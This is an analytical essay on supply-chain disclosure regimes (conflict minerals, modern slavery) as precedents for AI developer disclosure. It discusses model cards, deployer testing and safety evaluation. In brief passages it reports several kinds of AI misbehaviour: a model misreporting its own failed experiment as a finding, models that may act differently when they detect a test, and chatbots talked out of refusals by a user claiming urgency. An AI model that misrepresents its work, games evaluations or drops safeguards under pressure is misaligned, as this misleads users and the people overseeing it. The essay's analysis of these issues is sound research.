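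| Colorado, 2024 act (never in effect) | Developer of a high-risk system | Deployer; attorney general on request | How the developer evaluated the system, foreseeable limitations, safeguards | Discovery of discrimination, within 90 days | $20,000 per violation |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Developer of covered decision technology | Deployer | Known limitations, risks and unsuitable uses | Material update, within a reasonable time | $20,000 per violation, usually after 60 days to cure |
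| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Public; state emergency office | Results of catastrophic-risk assessments | New or substantially modified model | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer | Public; state oversight office | Safety framework, incidents | Incident, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Federal bill, 2023 text (not enacted) | Developer of a widely used model | Public and FTC | Evaluation performance, precautions on medical and other sensitive questions | For the FTC to decide | Civil penalties under the FTC Act |

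## Whether the discloser knows the facts it must disclose

A company that files under the US conflict-minerals rule usually buys finished parts, not ore. To find out where the tin in a circuit board came from, it has to trace the metal back through the assembler, board maker, solder maker and smelter, then through exporters and traders to a mine. It normally has a contract only with the assembler. An AI developer can examine its model directly, but not the products that its customers build on it.

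### How a company traces its minerals

Most companies begin by sending their suppliers a questionnaire. From a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings made in 2023, GAO estimated that 95% of companies surveyed their suppliers. Nearly all of these used the same form, the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template from the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body. A supplier that doesn't know which smelter processed its metal has to ask its own suppliers, and they have to ask theirs, until someone can name the smelter. A company may have about 1,000 suppliers across the levels of its supply chain.

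Among companies that surveyed their suppliers, 42% reported that some had not replied, and 43% of companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some distributors refused to take part because they do not manufacture anything. Other suppliers reported on everything they sell, so a company that had bought one type of capacitor could receive a list of smelters unconnected to that capacitor.

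The company uses the replies to form a preliminary view in its country-of-origin inquiry. In 2023, 47% of companies concluded that their minerals might have come from the DRC or its neighbours, 15% concluded that they had not, and 33% could not tell. After the inquiry, 94% of filers went on to due diligence.

More companies were uncertain after this second step than after the first. Of those that did due diligence, 62% could not say afterward whether their minerals came from the region, and none ruled it out. This may be partly because companies set themselves a lower standard in the first step, where they need only decide what they have reason to believe.

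### How many companies found the source

GAO has drawn similar samples since the first filings. Its *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) covers the filings of 2015, and a 2023 GAO report covers those of 2022.

| Year of filing | Reached a preliminary view on origin (all filers) | Could not confirm the source (companies that did due diligence) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | 51% | 53% |
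| 2023 | 63% | 62% |

The samples are too small to show whether the apparent improvement and later relapse in the last column are real. Each estimate has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, so the margin for the difference between two estimates can reach √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. The rise from 53% to 62% is well within that margin, and the earlier fall from 67% to 53% is about equal to it.

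The increase in preliminary views between 2015 and 2023 is statistically significant, according to GAO. It came from growth in the share of companies that decided their minerals might be from the region, from 29% to 47%. More companies therefore know that they may have a problem, but there is little sign that companies have become better at finding out whether they do.

Companies knew even less about who had profited. In 2015, about 97% of those that did due diligence could not say whether their minerals had financed or benefited armed groups. By 2023, 15% said they could, and every one of them reported that no armed group had benefited. Perhaps companies can trace their minerals only when the supply chain is clean. Or a company with an unwelcome finding may prefer to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

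Hardly anyone checks these answers. Only seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 attached an independent audit. The Dodd-Frank Act required the Department of Commerce to assess the accuracy of such audits, but officials there told GAO in 2016 that they lacked the expertise. As of February 2026, the department had taken no further action on GAO's recommendation that it plan how to make these assessments.

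### Why the smelter became the checkpoint

Ore has mineral and chemical traits that can help identify its origin, but smelting destroys them. *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can determine where a refined metal came from by examining it. The smelter is therefore the last business in the chain that handles the evidence. There are also few smelters, which is why GAO describes them as a "choke point". One audit of a smelter can serve a thousand filing companies that would otherwise each have to make their own inquiries about it.

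The Responsible Minerals Initiative runs the largest programme of this kind, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process. Independent assessors examine a smelter's management and purchasing, and the initiative publishes a list of the smelters that conform to its standard. A filing company can then compare that list with the smelters its suppliers have named. In 2023, 79% of filers used data from such a programme. Baik and colleagues found that certification also brings a smelter more customers.

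A company can learn that a smelter passed its audit and still not know which country the minerals came from. Smelters treat their sources as commercially sensitive, so some audit programmes give buyers only a risk category, and others combine the source countries of all their smelters in one list. The auditor knows more than the discloser, but the programme's confidentiality rules prevent it from sharing the details. This probably accounts for some of the 62%.

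The auditor itself relies largely on documents. GAO warned in 2016 that the documents were open to fraud and that processors often mix ore from several sources. For tin, tantalum and tungsten, workers at an approved mine bag the ore and attach an identifying tag, which is meant to stay with the ore until export. But in 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used tagging scheme had let minerals from unapproved mines, some of them occupied by armed groups, enter the supply chain under approved mines' tags. Government teams inspected only about two-thirds of the DRC's small-scale mining sites between 2017 and 2021, partly because many are remote and dangerous.

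Gold is the weakest point because it is valuable enough to smuggle in small quantities and one batch is easy to exchange for another. Legal export is also expensive, which encourages smuggling. The non-governmental organisation IMPACT estimated in 2021 that legally exporting and transporting gold from small-scale mines in the DRC cost 12% or 19% of its value, depending on the province. UN experts reported in 2019 that smugglers took most of this gold out through neighbouring countries, usually to Dubai. GAO describes how traders there and in the region can sell it into the official supply chain, so a refiner may receive it with plausible papers from somewhere else. An estimated 68% of the companies that filed in 2023 used gold, so this gap affects most of them.

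### Why a model is harder to certify than a metal

Like smelters, the developers of the leading AI models are few and supply a great many companies, so one good test by a developer could save thousands of customers from repeating it. But a smelter's certificate covers the metal's history, which a phone maker can't change, while a model's safety depends partly on what customers do with it after the developer has finished testing.

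The pharmacy chain, for example, will write a prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every question. If the prompt includes an instruction to refer all children's doses to a pharmacist, the model's own knowledge of those doses hardly matters. The chain will also connect tools such as the medicines database, and an outdated entry may then cause a wrong answer. It may pay for further training on its old customer messages, which can weaken behaviours from the developer's training, including refusals. Safety also depends on the users, because a tired parent might miss a dose ten times too high that a nurse would probably notice.

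*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares two traditions of safety work. Engineers have traditionally assessed a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety, and it covers most of what the pharmacy chain wants to know. People who work on the safety of leading AI models tend to focus on "upstream" safety, which concerns hazards that do not depend on a particular application, such as a model explaining how to make a bomb.

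A developer's accurate measurement of its model's error rate can still mislead a company that deploys the model in different circumstances. Suppose a model misstates 1% of adult doses and 10% of children's doses. If the developer tests it on nine questions about adults for every question about a child, it will report an error rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If half of a pharmacy chain's customers ask about children, the error rate they encounter will be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. To predict that rate, the chain would need the developer's separate results for adults and children, and the developer would need to know how often the chain's customers ask about each.

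### Is safety a property of the model at all?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further in *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that, with a few exceptions, safety questions make sense only if they specify where and how people will use the model. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into opening a harmful link. The message may be an ordinary request to click on something before a deadline. The harm lies in the page behind the link, which the model cannot access. A developer could make the model refuse to write such messages only by making it refuse to write many normal emails. More generally, people with bad intentions can always withhold the context that would reveal them, so a model trained to judge each request will allow some harmful uses and block some innocent ones.

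This is a strong argument about deliberate misuse, which the authors say is their main subject. They think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used. They exclude from their argument the harms of relying too heavily on a faulty model for medical or legal advice, and say it makes sense to study the model for such harms. A wrong dose at the pharmacy is a harm of this kind, so their argument does not excuse the developer from testing the model on doses.

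Cullen O'Keefe replied to them in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, agreeing with many of their points but objecting to ruling out any level in advance. He argues that some precautions work best in the model and others in the finished system or the place where people use it. For disclosure, it is useful to distinguish hazards that come with the model from those that don't. If a model learned an outdated dose for a common medicine, every product built on it will have the error until somebody catches it. The same is true if the model stops following its instructions after a little pressure. A developer can find both faults before any customer does.

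It is less certain that the developer will look for these facts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer has little reason to investigate misuse that it cannot prevent. If it showed that its model could run a serious hacking operation, it would have to admit to knowingly releasing a model that could be used that way, so it is better off not finding out. Managers who would rather not trace their companies' minerals are in much the same position. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that outsiders lead the testing for this kind of misuse.

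### Where the safeguards sit

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, there was a dispute over whether a test had measured the product that people actually use. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a study in which a consultancy put voters' questions to seven chatbots on behalf of a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises the report, 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

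Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, which other companies' software uses to send questions to the model, and that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's responses through the API and on the web and found them similar. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the data behind that comparison.

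Anthropic's defence offers little reassurance to a company that builds on Claude. The pharmacy chain would connect its assistant through the same API. If safeguards in Anthropic's own app do reduce errors, a test of the app would make the model look safer than the version the chain receives. Anthropic also told NPR that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai, its consumer app, to improve responses to people who ask for voting advice. A customer that builds its own product writes its own instructions and would have to make a similar improvement itself. A test result is therefore of limited use to a deployer unless the developer states which interface it tested and which safeguards were on.

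NPR also ran a small test in which reporters posing as voters asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York races. All five declined at first. The reporters overcame most of the refusals by claiming to be in a hurry, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Google's Gemini had given a list of candidates to at least some of the invented voters. A developer that stopped after the first question would have recorded five refusals. The pharmacy chain's persistent customer, who wants a dose without waiting for a pharmacist, could well use the same excuse.

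### General scores and particular jobs

Developers often describe a model by its benchmark scores, which are results on standard sets of questions that let buyers compare models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and also grades models on work its own staff do, such as planning research and designing charts. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 on Epoch's work.

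The two companies' previous models had been close on both measures. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that each averaged 65% on the work tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, though Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 led on software alone. A buyer who concluded from October's results that models with similar index scores would perform similarly at work would have been badly wrong a month later.

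These results concern capability, not safety, and the tasks come from a single organisation, but they are still a reason for caution about any general score. If a broad average can hide a 17-point gap in office work, a broad safety score could hide a similar gap in answers about medicines, and only a test on questions about medicines would reveal it.

Hong and colleagues suggest several causes for the difference between benchmarks and work. Benchmark authors prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models towards the benchmark. A faulty set-up can also look like a finding. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported the failures as a discovery about those models.

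Safety tests can also mislead a developer because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. An examiner who asks fifty unnaturally tidy questions about overdoses may get more careful answers than a customer who mentions a dose halfway through a muddled complaint about a late delivery. Repeating the test makes the result more precise but no more representative of ordinary use. A developer can use more realistic questions or compare its results with real conversations, but it cannot easily prove that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

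### Who can know what

A developer can state firmly which version of the model it tested, on what questions, through which interface, with which safeguards on, how often the model failed, and which tests it never ran. Some faults, such as outdated knowledge of a medicine, occur wherever the model is used, so test results about them are useful to almost every customer. For these faults, a developer has much less excuse than a phone maker for reporting that it could not determine the answer.

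Only the pharmacy chain, or the software firm that builds its assistant, can find out how the finished product performs, for instance by watching whether pharmacists catch the assistant's mistakes. If the model's developer promised a particular error rate for the assistant, it would be guessing.

Developers learn something from how people use their models. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which about 0.01% of US conversations on Claude.ai included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Anthropic can learn a good deal about its own app from such an analysis, but much less about other companies' products. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of what 13 organisations publish, likewise found that providers that host their own services can track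 how and why people use them. A developer can't track use this way when customers download the model and run it on their own computers.

For many kinds of harm, there may be no figure to disclose. Partnership on AI found that the public does not know how common harms and serious incidents are, and that providers report on sexual images of children but not on how often other misuse occurs. Companies may hold some of this information, and a law could require them to disclose it. But a parent who gives a child the wrong dose may never connect the illness with the assistant, in which case neither the chain nor the developer will hear about it. Somebody would have to follow up with customers to estimate how often that happens, and none of the disclosure laws described so far requires this.

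## Why supply-chain statements filled up with stock wording

A company that does not know where its tin comes from can still report how many suppliers it asked, how many replied and which smelters they named. In the first year of the US conflict-minerals rule, 99% of the large companies that filed a full report said they had surveyed their suppliers, but only 47% gave the response rate and 31% named smelters. The reports were vague partly because companies lacked information, but many companies also left out things they knew.

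The figures come from *Written Statement of Jeff Schwartz* (Schwartz, 2015), a law professor's testimony to Congress. Schwartz read every filing by a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and recorded which required steps each company reported. Of the 207 companies that filed, 182 submitted the full report. Of those 182, 134 had checked the smelters in their supply chains against an industry list of smelters that had passed an audit, so they knew at least some of the smelters' names. Only 50 of the 134 published any names.

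About 71% of the companies listed the products that they had not found to be conflict free, but most used categories as broad as "apparel" or "household products". TJX, which owns the discount stores TJ Maxx and Marshalls, reported that its apparel might contain conflict minerals, without mentioning the stores. Almost every company concluded that it could not determine the status of its products, or gave no conclusion. Only Intel claimed to have a conflict-free product, and no company said that any of its products was not conflict free. A shopper or investor who read all 182 reports would have had very little basis for preferring one company to another.

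### Scoring the slavery statements

*Mandated Social Disclosure* found a similar result in California. In January 2012, days after the state's act took effect, the researchers searched the websites of 105 retailers. For each of the act's five topics, they gave a company one point for a general statement and two for an extensive one. Of the 87 retailers that had published something, 78 covered all five topics, but 50 had no extensive statements and only four had extensive statements on every topic. Even two points did not require much, since Office Depot earned them for training although its course on slavery and trafficking had not started.

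*Transparency in Supply Chains (TISC)* (Pinnington, Benstead and Meehan, 2022) applied a stricter test to 95 suppliers of the British government. It used a framework with 42 criteria covering the six topics in the British act, developed by the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies and non-governmental organisations. Level 1 means basic compliance with official guidance, while levels 2 and 3 require signs of a genuine attempt to understand and manage the risks. The study also rated each statement's openness on a five-point scale. Eighty statements showed no meaningful transparency, nine showed "very little", and none earned the top rating of "good".

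These suppliers resemble AI developers more than California's retailers do, because they sell to a professional buyer under long contracts. Selling to such a buyer evidently did not make their statements specific. But the government had only recently told its purchasing staff how to evaluate slavery risks in tenders, so probably few of them were asking for detail.

In *Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK*, Young and Gad (2022) examined 100 London-listed companies for the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees company reporting in Britain. They scored 90 features of each company's slavery statement and annual report as absent, partial or full. Twelve companies had no statement, although the Modern Slavery Act covered all 100. Young and Gad judged only 36% of the reports clear and easy to read. Extra length did not necessarily help, and some very long statements were mostly stock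 wording.

Both British studies sorted their results by the act's six topics. The table gives the percentage of companies that reached each standard.

| Topic | Government suppliers, level 1 or above | Government suppliers, level 2 or above | Listed companies, full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | 94% | 3% | 46% |
| Structure and supply chains | 86% | 6% | 42% |
| Training | 65% | 3% | 26% |
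| Due diligence | 64% | 2% | 39% |
| Risk assessment | 44% | 3% | 36% |
| Effectiveness | 33% | 0% | 17% |

The two groups were scored on different scales, so the columns do not show which group wrote better statements. The figures for government suppliers' training and due diligence are also rough, because two researchers each scored half the sample and their scores differed significantly on those topics. Still, both groups did best on policies and worst on effectiveness. A company already has its policies on file, but it must measure something before it can report on effectiveness, and the result may be embarrassing.

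The Australian evidence comes more from interviews than from scores. *Submission to the Anti-Slavery Commissioner's Strategic Plan* (O'Brien and Coneybeer, 2025) draws on interviews with people at anti-slavery organisations and an analysis of fashion companies' responses to the Australian act. Organisations that had analysed the statements reported that very few referred to evidence-based changes. The fashion companies mostly placed responsibility on their suppliers and ignored their own demands for low prices and quick delivery, which can worsen conditions in the factories.

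### What the phrases leave out

The clothing chain Jos. A. Bank told Californians that it audits "most of its suppliers" for trafficking and slavery. The sentence leaves out how many suppliers the company has, whether they knew the auditors were coming and what the auditors found. Talbots, another clothing chain, reported that an independent firm audited 33% of its clothing factories, its purchasing agent's staff audited the other 67%, and about 4% of factories received unannounced visits. Readers can use the last figure, though unflattering, to judge how easily a factory could have prepared for the auditors.

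In *Reading between the lines*, Meehan and Pinnington (2023) describe three ways companies use such ambiguity. They went line by line through 66 statements by major suppliers to the British government, recording what each company claimed and left out, and judged that only 5% showed sufficient action. Their sample probably overlaps with the sample of 95 suppliers, and two researchers worked on both studies, so the results are not fully independent.

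The most common pattern was defensive reassurance, in which a company gives the impression of good practice without evidence. The engineering company Babcock, for example, wrote that "our exposure to the risks of modern slavery is low" and that it had identified no instances that year. The strength of that second claim as evidence depends on how thoroughly the company looked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one supplier in ten uses forced labour and an audit detects it half the time. Each audit of a randomly chosen supplier has a 5% chance of finding a case. A company that audits five suppliers will find nothing 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time, compared with 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6% for one that audits a hundred. Finding no instances is therefore strong evidence that exposure is low after a hundred audits but almost none after five, and Babcock could have written the same sentence in either case.

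Companies also transfer responsibility by writing the duty into their suppliers' contracts. One company expected all its suppliers "to adopt adequate ethics and values". It did not explain what would count as adequate, how it would check, or whether it would pay prices that let a supplier comply. Meehan and Pinnington noticed that companies used words like "strive" and "encourage" about themselves, but "mandates" and "expects" about their suppliers, which were often smaller and less powerful.

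In scope reduction, a company limits which suppliers it examines. One company wrote that it was "not practical" to have a direct relationship with every link in its supply chain, which is true of most large companies. But companies usually focused on the direct suppliers on which they spent most. This was likely to leave out subcontractors and low-paid labour contracts, where the risk to workers may be highest. A company that examines only its largest contracts may then conclude that it has no problem.

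An AI developer could use all three patterns in a model card. It could write that it tested the model extensively and found no serious concerns on medical topics, that customers are responsible for checking doses, and that it cannot anticipate every use. All of this could be true, and the pharmacy chain would still not know how often the model misstates a child's dose.

### Whether companies improved with practice

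British statements have improved somewhat. Young and Gad compared their results with those of a 2018 review that used much the same template to assess the hundred largest listed companies. Their sample did better on most topics, even though it included many smaller companies, which tend to disclose less. Due diligence, risk assessment and effectiveness were still the weak areas.

*We Scored Every FTSE 350 Modern Slavery Statement* (Gad and Young, 2026) used software to assess the statements that Britain's 350 largest listed companies had available in March 2025. The statements averaged almost 90% for describing policies, governance and commitments, but 37% for evidence that the companies had carried them out. Technology companies averaged 22% on evidence, the lowest of any sector. Because the method is new, these scores cannot show how much has changed since 2022.

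Every year since 2023, the investment manager CCLA has scored large British companies on their statements and on what they do to find and remedy slavery. In the 2025 round, 60 companies raised their scores and, according to CCLA (2025), 22 moved up one of its five tiers. The Tablet's *UK companies must do more to tackle modern slavery, CCLA benchmark shows* reported that the top tier had 12 companies, the same number as a year earlier. The average score barely moved, from 36 points out of 62, or 58%, in 2024 to 59.6% in the latest British results (CCLA, 2026). More encouragingly, CCLA found that the number of companies disclosing actual cases of modern slavery had risen every year. But these companies know that an investor is scoring them, so the trend may not extend to companies that nobody scores.

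In Australia, O'Brien and Coneybeer's interviewees thought companies were perhaps getting better at identifying risks, by learning from others in their sector, but had not started addressing them. Many wanted the law to make each company report on the promises in its previous statement. A British example shows why. The builders' merchant Travis Perkins wrote that it would "set appropriate KPIs [key performance indicators] during 2019". Its next statement contained one, on training, and did not mention KPIs again.

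### Why companies wrote this way

The British act lets companies choose their topics, and many avoided the hardest ones. That freedom explains the missing topics better than it explains the vague text. California prescribes five headings, but most retailers wrote something general under each. Australia also prescribes topics, and O'Brien and Coneybeer still describe companies' compliance as box-ticking. The compulsory items in the EU's Annex XII could have the same result.

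British law lets companies report that they have taken no steps, so any paragraph about a company's values exceeds the legal minimum. Few companies would want to admit on their homepage that they have done nothing, and such a paragraph is an easy way to avoid it. The argument that this right encourages stock wording rests on reasoning, because none of the studies tested how it affects the wording of British statements. The right also cannot be the main cause, because Australia requires companies to describe their actions and has similar problems.

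**Weak penalties.** The basic penalty for a missing or deficient conflict-minerals filing was $100 a day, and Schwartz notes that several SEC leaders had made their dislike of the task clear. The agency expected 5,994 companies to file but received 1,319 filings. Schwartz considers the estimate reasonable and suspects that many companies didn't comply. In California, almost half the retailers that published a statement left out the required link on their homepage. These are good reasons to think that weak penalties lead to missing documents, but stronger penalties might not make the documents informative. Pinnington and colleagues cite research that found British companies did better at environmental reporting under weak legislation than Spanish companies did under stricter rules, apparently because the British companies accepted the official guidance as legitimate.

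A company can be sued over a false figure, while a vague assurance is hard to prove false. This gives companies a clear reason to be vague, but there is little evidence that it shaped these statements. Schwartz notes that investors rarely use the main provision for suing over misstatements in such filings, because its requirements are strict. He did find that companies read the rule narrowly. It asked for the smelters that processed the minerals in a company's own products, so many companies named none when their suppliers had listed every smelter they used. Other companies published the list with a caveat, so disclosure was possible.

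Companies may have feared investors more than courts. *Mandated Social Disclosure* found that retailers' shares fell by a combined 2.29% relative to the market around the California Senate's vote and the governor's signature, and it suggests that managers may have kept their statements vague for this reason. Its results fit that explanation poorly, because clothing and shoe retailers lost 3.22%, compared with 1.44% for the others, yet wrote more detailed statements. They scored about two points higher out of ten, after allowing for size and earlier social reporting.

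Public scrutiny is a better guide to which companies give detail. Clothing retailers had long faced criticism over working conditions in factories. Companies that sell everyday consumer goods were under the most sustained pressure from investors. In Gad and Young's scoring, they averaged 59% on evidence, nearly three times the figure for technology companies. Companies at greater risk disclosed more on average. This may be because they have more to report, although they also have more to hide.

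Of the companies that filed full conflict-minerals reports, 92% used the same industry survey and 82% organised their account around the same five steps from international guidance. Schwartz thinks the shared survey is sensible, since it saves each company from inventing its own. But companies described the procedure they had in common and left out the results, which would have distinguished them. Some also shared their wording. In California, Gap and the underwear maker Maidenform used almost identical sentences to require suppliers to "agree to be bound by our Code of Vendor Conduct". One may have copied the other, or a lawyer or consultant may have supplied both. Pinnington and colleagues also found that British statements were converging on a minimum acceptable standard. None of these studies followed a statement through its drafting, however, so the influence of shared advisers is a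 guess.

Some companies also had nothing specific to report. Of the 95 government suppliers, 93 described neither past work to map their supply chains nor plans to do so. Pinnington and colleagues conclude that failure to investigate is a bigger problem than reluctance to disclose. That may be right for slavery, but the 84 American companies that knew smelters' names and withheld them show that reluctance matters too. Reluctance is likely to matter more among AI developers, because they can test their own models.

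### Companies that published numbers

A minority of companies wrote useful statements under the same laws. Microsoft and Hewlett Packard (HP) gave figures for their audits and the problems they had found. HP reported that eight suppliers showed signs of modern slavery, including charging workers recruitment fees and, in one case, withholding passports. Vodafone explained how it selects and monitors suppliers, and why it surveys workers about overtime, which often accompanies other abuses. A careless reader might think worse of HP than of Babcock, which had found nothing, so a company that expects such readers has a reason to withhold its findings.

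Writing a statement might also change a company, even if no outsider reads it. Schwartz discusses the business scholars Robert Eccles and George Serafeim, who suggest that companies may change what they do to change what they report. There are some signs of internal activity. In the first conflict-minerals reports, 87% of companies had set up a team and 85% had adopted a policy. In Young and Gad's sample, the chief executive or chair signed 80% of the slavery statements. But only 29% of the American companies had a plan to deal with risky suppliers, and none reported having acted on it. Only 15% of the British companies discussed slavery among the main risks in their annual reports. Schwartz saw little evidence of internal change, but he was looking at the first year, when companies had had little time to change.

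All of these studies measure what companies wrote, which is an unreliable guide to what they did. Pinnington and colleagues infer that companies reporting little were doing little, since a company would want credit for its efforts. Gad and Young believe companies often do more than their statements show, but their article promotes a tool for improving statements, so they have an interest in that conclusion. Both could be right about different companies. A busy purchasing department may never tell the person who drafts the statement about its factory visits. A company may also describe a policy that its buyers ignore.

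## Whether readers take in what the documents say

HP benefits from being open about slavery among its suppliers only if readers can tell a company that searched thoroughly from one that barely looked, and most consumers probably can't.

*The Limitations of Supply Chain Disclosure Regimes* (Chilton and Sarfaty, 2017) tested whether readers take in what supply chain disclosures say by having a nationally representative sample rate them. Respondents consistently rated disclosures that reported a low level of due diligence almost as highly as those that reported a high level.

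Sarfaty and Chilton had expected consumers to struggle with supply-chain disclosures, which describe a company rather than the product a shopper is choosing. The disclosures also describe procedures such as audits, which are a weak guide to how suppliers treat their workers. And risks vary so much between industries that the same procedure may be enough for one company and inadequate for another. A reader who doesn't know how common forced labour is in garment factories can't judge whether auditing a third of them is good or bad.

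Such a reader can barely tell a careful company's statement from a careless one's, even if an expert could do so easily. Replacing stock wording with specific facts would not help that reader much. The respondents had nothing at stake, so people spending their own money might read more closely. But shoppers rarely have a disclosure in front of them, as the respondents did.

### What American households did with company reports

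Sinja Leonelli and three other accounting researchers studied more than 24,000 American consumers whose purchases were already tracked by Numerator, a market research company. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute summarises the results in *How Do Consumers Use Firm Disclosure?* (2024). When deciding what to buy, 69% said they consult friends and family, and 62% read customer reviews. Only 9% use companies' reports on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, which include the treatment of workers, and 3% use annual reports. But 78% did not know that ESG reports exist, so most of the people who don't use them are not ignoring them on purpose.

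The researchers then showed each participant profiles of 15 real products, some of which the participant had bought before, and randomly varied the additional information in each profile. Some profiles included a fact about the company's social or environmental record. For example, the profile of a frozen breakfast bowl mentioned that its maker, Tyson Foods, gives money and food to local food banks. Other profiles linked to the full ESG report, and others had financial news, product reviews or no additional information.

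According to Chicago Booth, the university's business school, households that opened an ESG report on a product bought 1.2% more of it over the next two weeks. A fact about the company's social record raised purchases by 0.3%. Both effects had disappeared by the third or fourth week. The 1.2% may overstate the reports' effect, because households chose which reports to open and may have picked products they already liked.

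Of the participants who remembered the survey later, 65% said it had not changed their shopping. Most said they had forgotten the information or had no time to think about companies while buying groceries. Many of them cared about the subject, and about a third of all participants had reported a strong preference for responsible companies. BFI also reports that people who distrusted companies' ESG disclosures were more likely to open the reports, so those who read a report are not always the easiest to reassure.

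Maximilian Muhn, one of the researchers, concluded that "maybe providing more disclosure geared toward consumers is not the right lever". The experiment supports his conclusion for groceries, but it tested favourable facts that companies had chosen to publish. Consumers might be more likely to remember a report that a company used forced labour.

Individual investors also seem less interested in environmental, social and governance (ESG) news than in other company news. In *The Irrelevance of ESG Disclosure to Retail Investors*, Moss, Naughton and Wang found that the number of people holding a company's shares fluctuated about 15% less around ESG press releases than around other releases. Some investors may have read the ESG news and decided it did not affect the value of the shares.

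### Purchasing departments as readers

A purchasing department has advantages over a shopper because it buys in bulk, can ask the supplier questions, and employs people to compare offers. Some evidence suggests that business buyers respond to information about suppliers' conduct when it reaches them in a convenient form. In 2017, the data company Thomson Reuters extended its ratings of corporate social responsibility from the largest American listed companies to smaller ones. Darendeli, Fiechter and colleagues (2022) compared newly rated suppliers with suppliers that already had ratings, and found that a comparatively low new rating reduced a supplier's contracts with corporate customers. However, these buyers were responding to ratings that someone else had compiled, so they did not have to read the underlying information themselves.

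Readers treat less convenient documents differently, judging by British universities, which both write modern slavery statements and buy from companies that publish them. Together the universities spend more than £15 billion a year, some of it on electronics, clothing and food, where the risk of forced labour is high. For *Organisational Responses to Mandatory Modern Slavery Disclosure Legislation*, Rogerson, Crane and colleagues (2020) interviewed the people responsible for the statements at 33 of the 131 universities large enough for the Modern Slavery Act to cover. All but seven of the interviewees worked in purchasing.

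The people interviewed had written the statements, and their accounts help explain why so many read alike. A purchasing consortium, which negotiates prices on behalf of many universities, had circulated a template. One head of procurement recalled that "in year one we got a template actually from someone else" and that the department had mostly copied the other institution. Lawyers at seminars in 2015 had advised universities to cover the act's criteria and go no further. Loughborough and Leicester, which shared a director of procurement, published nearly identical statements. Shared advisers and templates did spread stock wording, at least in a sector whose members are used to helping one another.

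The universities did little more with suppliers' statements than check that they existed. Most used an online platform that pools data about suppliers, including whether each has published a statement. The interviewees knew little about how these platforms worked and did not use them for much else. Many universities had also written modern slavery clauses into their contracts. One university had a contractual right to audit a supplier unannounced, but its head of procurement said, "I think we would be the first university ever to do that."

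Most interviewees said they lacked the resources to look into supply chains. One manager said the staff had skills as buyers but not as supply chain managers. The consortia had handled suppliers for so long that many departments had lost that ability or never needed it. Even a skilled reader would have missed some purchases, because academics and other staff routinely bought things outside the agreed contracts.

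Senior people did not demand more either. For two years running, one university failed to find a board member willing to sign its statement. In October 2018 the Home Office wrote to every organisation covered by the act, threatening action against those that did not comply. A manager at one consortium received no questions about the letter from its members.

Some interviewees did read one document with interest, an annual review by Olga Martin-Ortega, an academic at the University of Greenwich, that picks out good practice in universities' statements. One head of procurement had read her review but said, "I haven't looked at any other statements". Maciá found something similar in the conflict-minerals filings, where companies had higher sales after a non-profit organisation scored them well. Busy readers may be willing to use an expert's comparison without ever opening the documents behind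 it.

The universities that took part were probably more interested in the subject than most, since 56 of the 104 the researchers contacted did not reply and 15 dropped out after some emails. The study is also a limited guide to AI, because a university does not suffer when a supplier mistreats workers abroad, whereas a pharmacy chain that launches a faulty assistant may end up in court. Rogerson and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the public sector. Nobody seems to have measured how often public purchasers read a supplier's statement in full, or how often doing so changed who won the contract.

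### Safety data sheets for chemicals

A closer precedent for AI documentation is the safety data sheet, which a supplier of a hazardous chemical must give to the businesses that use it. The supplier knows the chemical but not the workshop where it is used, much as an AI developer knows its model but not the assistant that a pharmacy builds with it. The chemical puts the business's own staff at risk, so the scheme does not depend on the business caring about strangers.

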